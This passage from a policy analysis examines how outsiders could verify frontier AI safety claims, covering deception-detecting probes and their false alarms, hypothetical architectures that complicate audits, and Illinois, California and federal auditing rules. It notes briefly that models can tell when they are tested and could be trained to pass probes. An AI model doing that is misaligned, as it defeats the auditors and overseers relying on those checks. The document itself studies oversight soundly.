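Evidence from inside a model could reduce the problem. A linear probe is a simple classifier that searches a model's internal activity for patterns, such as those that accompany deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, an auditor would face many false alarms if deception were rare. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, then in a million responses the probe would flag nearly all of the 1,000 deceptive ones and almost 10,000 honest ones. Only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

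The researchers in that study also had access to the model's internals, which evaluators don't have under current laws. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which a company would support a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, with three kinds of internal evidence:

1. a probe that predicts when a request is of the relevant kind
2. an experiment that finds which internal components cause the refusal, by altering them and watching what changes
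3. a comparison showing that the pattern appeared during safety training

An outside verifier would reproduce each result in a sealed computing environment, to keep the company's weights secret, and would publish the outcome even if the results could not be reproduced. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are possible now for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest. A company could also train its model to pass the probe. Seth and Sankarapu write that if the trial failed, governments should ask developers to provide evidence for narrower claims.

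### Whether an architecture change would widen the gap

Seth and Sankarapu think AI agents have already made safety claims harder to check. An agent's small errors can build up over a long task, it can act through many tools, several agents may share responsibility for a result, and models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. The invented systems would have all these problems, but some would be easier to check in certain ways.

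System B writes no text, so probes trained to recognise deceptive answers would be of little use, and researchers would have to collect new examples of deception from its actions. But testers could learn a lot from what it did. They could put it in a copy of a company's network and see whether it broke in, rather than guess from its answers. System B also took only 10^24 operations to train, so it would probably be small enough for the sealed environments that cannot yet hold the largest models.

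System A, which updates itself every night, would be harder to check in almost every way. By the end of a six-week study, the version an auditor started with would be 42 updates old, and a probe that worked in January might fail by March because the model's internal patterns had shifted. If the developer instead stored what the system learned in a database of readable notes, an auditor could look it up, though there might be far too much to read.

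Auditors would have to examine System C's five models as a team. If the models exchanged messages in ordinary language, those messages would be valuable evidence, though they might not mean exactly what they appear to. System D's internals are no harder to study than those of any large language model, but outsiders need the developer's permission to study them and may not know that the system exists.

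The gap between evaluators and developers would probably widen at first after any large change in AI systems, because evaluators would have to rebuild their tests and their tools for looking inside models, and the developer would have a head start. It might narrow later if the new systems were smaller or easier to interpret. In the meantime, the company's conduct would be much easier to check than the model. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it listed, who approved the release, and whether staff objected, without knowing how to detect deception in a model.

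### What auditors would do

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use confidential information to check both AI models and their developers' conduct. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. The proposal has more than 40 contributors, many from research groups that evaluate AI models, so some of their employers could gain from a market for audits.

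Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is about the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level in the near term for the companies closest to the state of the art. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

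Their proposal would cope with an architecture change better than the state laws in three ways. It defines "frontier" systems as general-purpose ones whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so System B would qualify despite its low training compute. Auditors would examine internal use as well as products, so System D would be included. Each finding would also come with the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when they no longer did. For example, a finding about System A might be valid until updates had used 1 per cent of the original training compute, in which case it would expire on the 20th night. That would be inconvenient for the developer, but readers would know that the report was out of date.

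### Auditing laws

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor must be competent in frontier AI safety, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. The developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

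The auditor's report has to state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. An audit could have caught the discrepancy that the Midas Project alleged, and the auditor could see any internal assessments that OpenAI made but did not publish. An auditor could also learn about System D, because the framework has to cover internal use. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits check companies against their own standards. A company with a weak framework could pass every year. Illinois also requires audits only above 10^26 operations, so System B would not need one, and System C probably would not either.

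The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits. Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and research on other ways to pay auditors. Funding is already a practical issue. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The investigation also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An investigator without its own funds may depend on the company it is investigating, though these facts don't show that METR's findings were biased.

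California took a different approach in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws on the people who do the checking. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, deals with "independent verification organisations", which would assess the risks of AI systems (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, a state agency must take steps towards choosing and regulating these organisations and set up working groups to identify standards. AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

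Neither law requires a developer to hire an assessor. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, welcomed amendments in August that made this explicit and removed a proposed state commission on AI standards, though it still opposed both bills. Under an early version of SB 813, if an approved organisation had certified a model that later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Legislators dropped that provision, so developers have less reason to volunteer for an assessment.

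These laws should outlast a change of architecture. The definition of a covered audit refers to a company's controls and legal duties, not to language models or computing power. SB 813 similarly refers to the risks of an AI system or model. If California later required audits, it would already have a way to decide who could do them. But the register will be only as good as its auditors' methods, which will lag behind a new kind of system.

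The federal government is also relying on voluntary checks. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to measure the companies against. An executive order in June also promised a voluntary assessment programme, but critics have faulted the administration for keeping the details private, according to MLex (2026).

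The table shows how far each check depends on the kind of model, with System B as the test case.

| Check | Whom it covers | Would it cover System B? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit by California's Attorney General | Large developers with models above 10^26 operations | No | In force |
| Illinois audit | Large developers with models above 10^26 operations | No | Begins in 2028 |
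| Audits by California's registered auditors | Companies that commission an audit of their compliance with state law | Only if a state law applies to its developer | Register due by 2029 |
| Assessment under California's SB 813 | Companies that volunteer | If its developer volunteers | State preparations due by 2028 |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Six named companies | Only if one of the six built it | Auditors due by 31 December |
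| Evaluation by the European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Probably | In force |
| Audits as Brundage and colleagues propose | Companies close to the state of the art | Yes | Proposal |

The only two compulsory checks in the United States are also the two that depend most on training compute. The others would adapt more easily, but companies can decline most of them.

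### Trusting and verifying

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a group led by Scott Singer, defends California's general approach and asks how the state should carry it out. That approach is the California Report's "trust but verify", in which public bodies check what companies report. The group thinks early decisions, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports, will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

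The group says that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. It also wants the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The Hugging Face incident supports the recommendation on incident reporting. By calling for stronger evaluation, the group concedes a good deal, because a "trust but verify" policy has little value until someone can verify what developers disclose.

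People with that expertise are scarce, and they move between the institutions involved. Michael Chen, one of the writers, has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the original California Report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, is at OpenAI. They moved after their work on the report. Such moves can give officials knowledge they need, but they make it harder to find auditors with no ties to the companies.

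John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) is more favorable to the state laws, and argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for requiring developers to publish first and regulating them in detail later. It is weaker for a system that outsiders cannot check, because publishing more claims about it would not help officials work out which were true.

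### What federal law could displace

All the American rules depend on Congress leaving them in place. The draft federal bill from June would copy the states' rules, but another bill could replace them with weaker or stronger ones. Newsom called for national AI rules when he signed the auditing laws. OpenAI supported those laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, as Xinhua reported.

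Unlike the state laws, federal rules based on capability could cover System B without anyone having to revise a compute threshold. But officials would need to measure capability, even in systems that nobody had yet designed good tests for, and a developer could benefit if its model scored badly. Training compute is a flawed measure, but it is much easier to verify.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, a developer can comply by following a federal law or guidance document that state officials have designated as equivalent. To qualify, the law or document must have comparable rules on incidents and catastrophic risk and require independent audits. According to Morrison Foerster, the equivalence rules in California and New York have no audit condition. The Illinois condition applies only to what the state accepts by choice, so Congress could still remove the audits without replacing them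 if it expressly overrode state laws on frontier AI.
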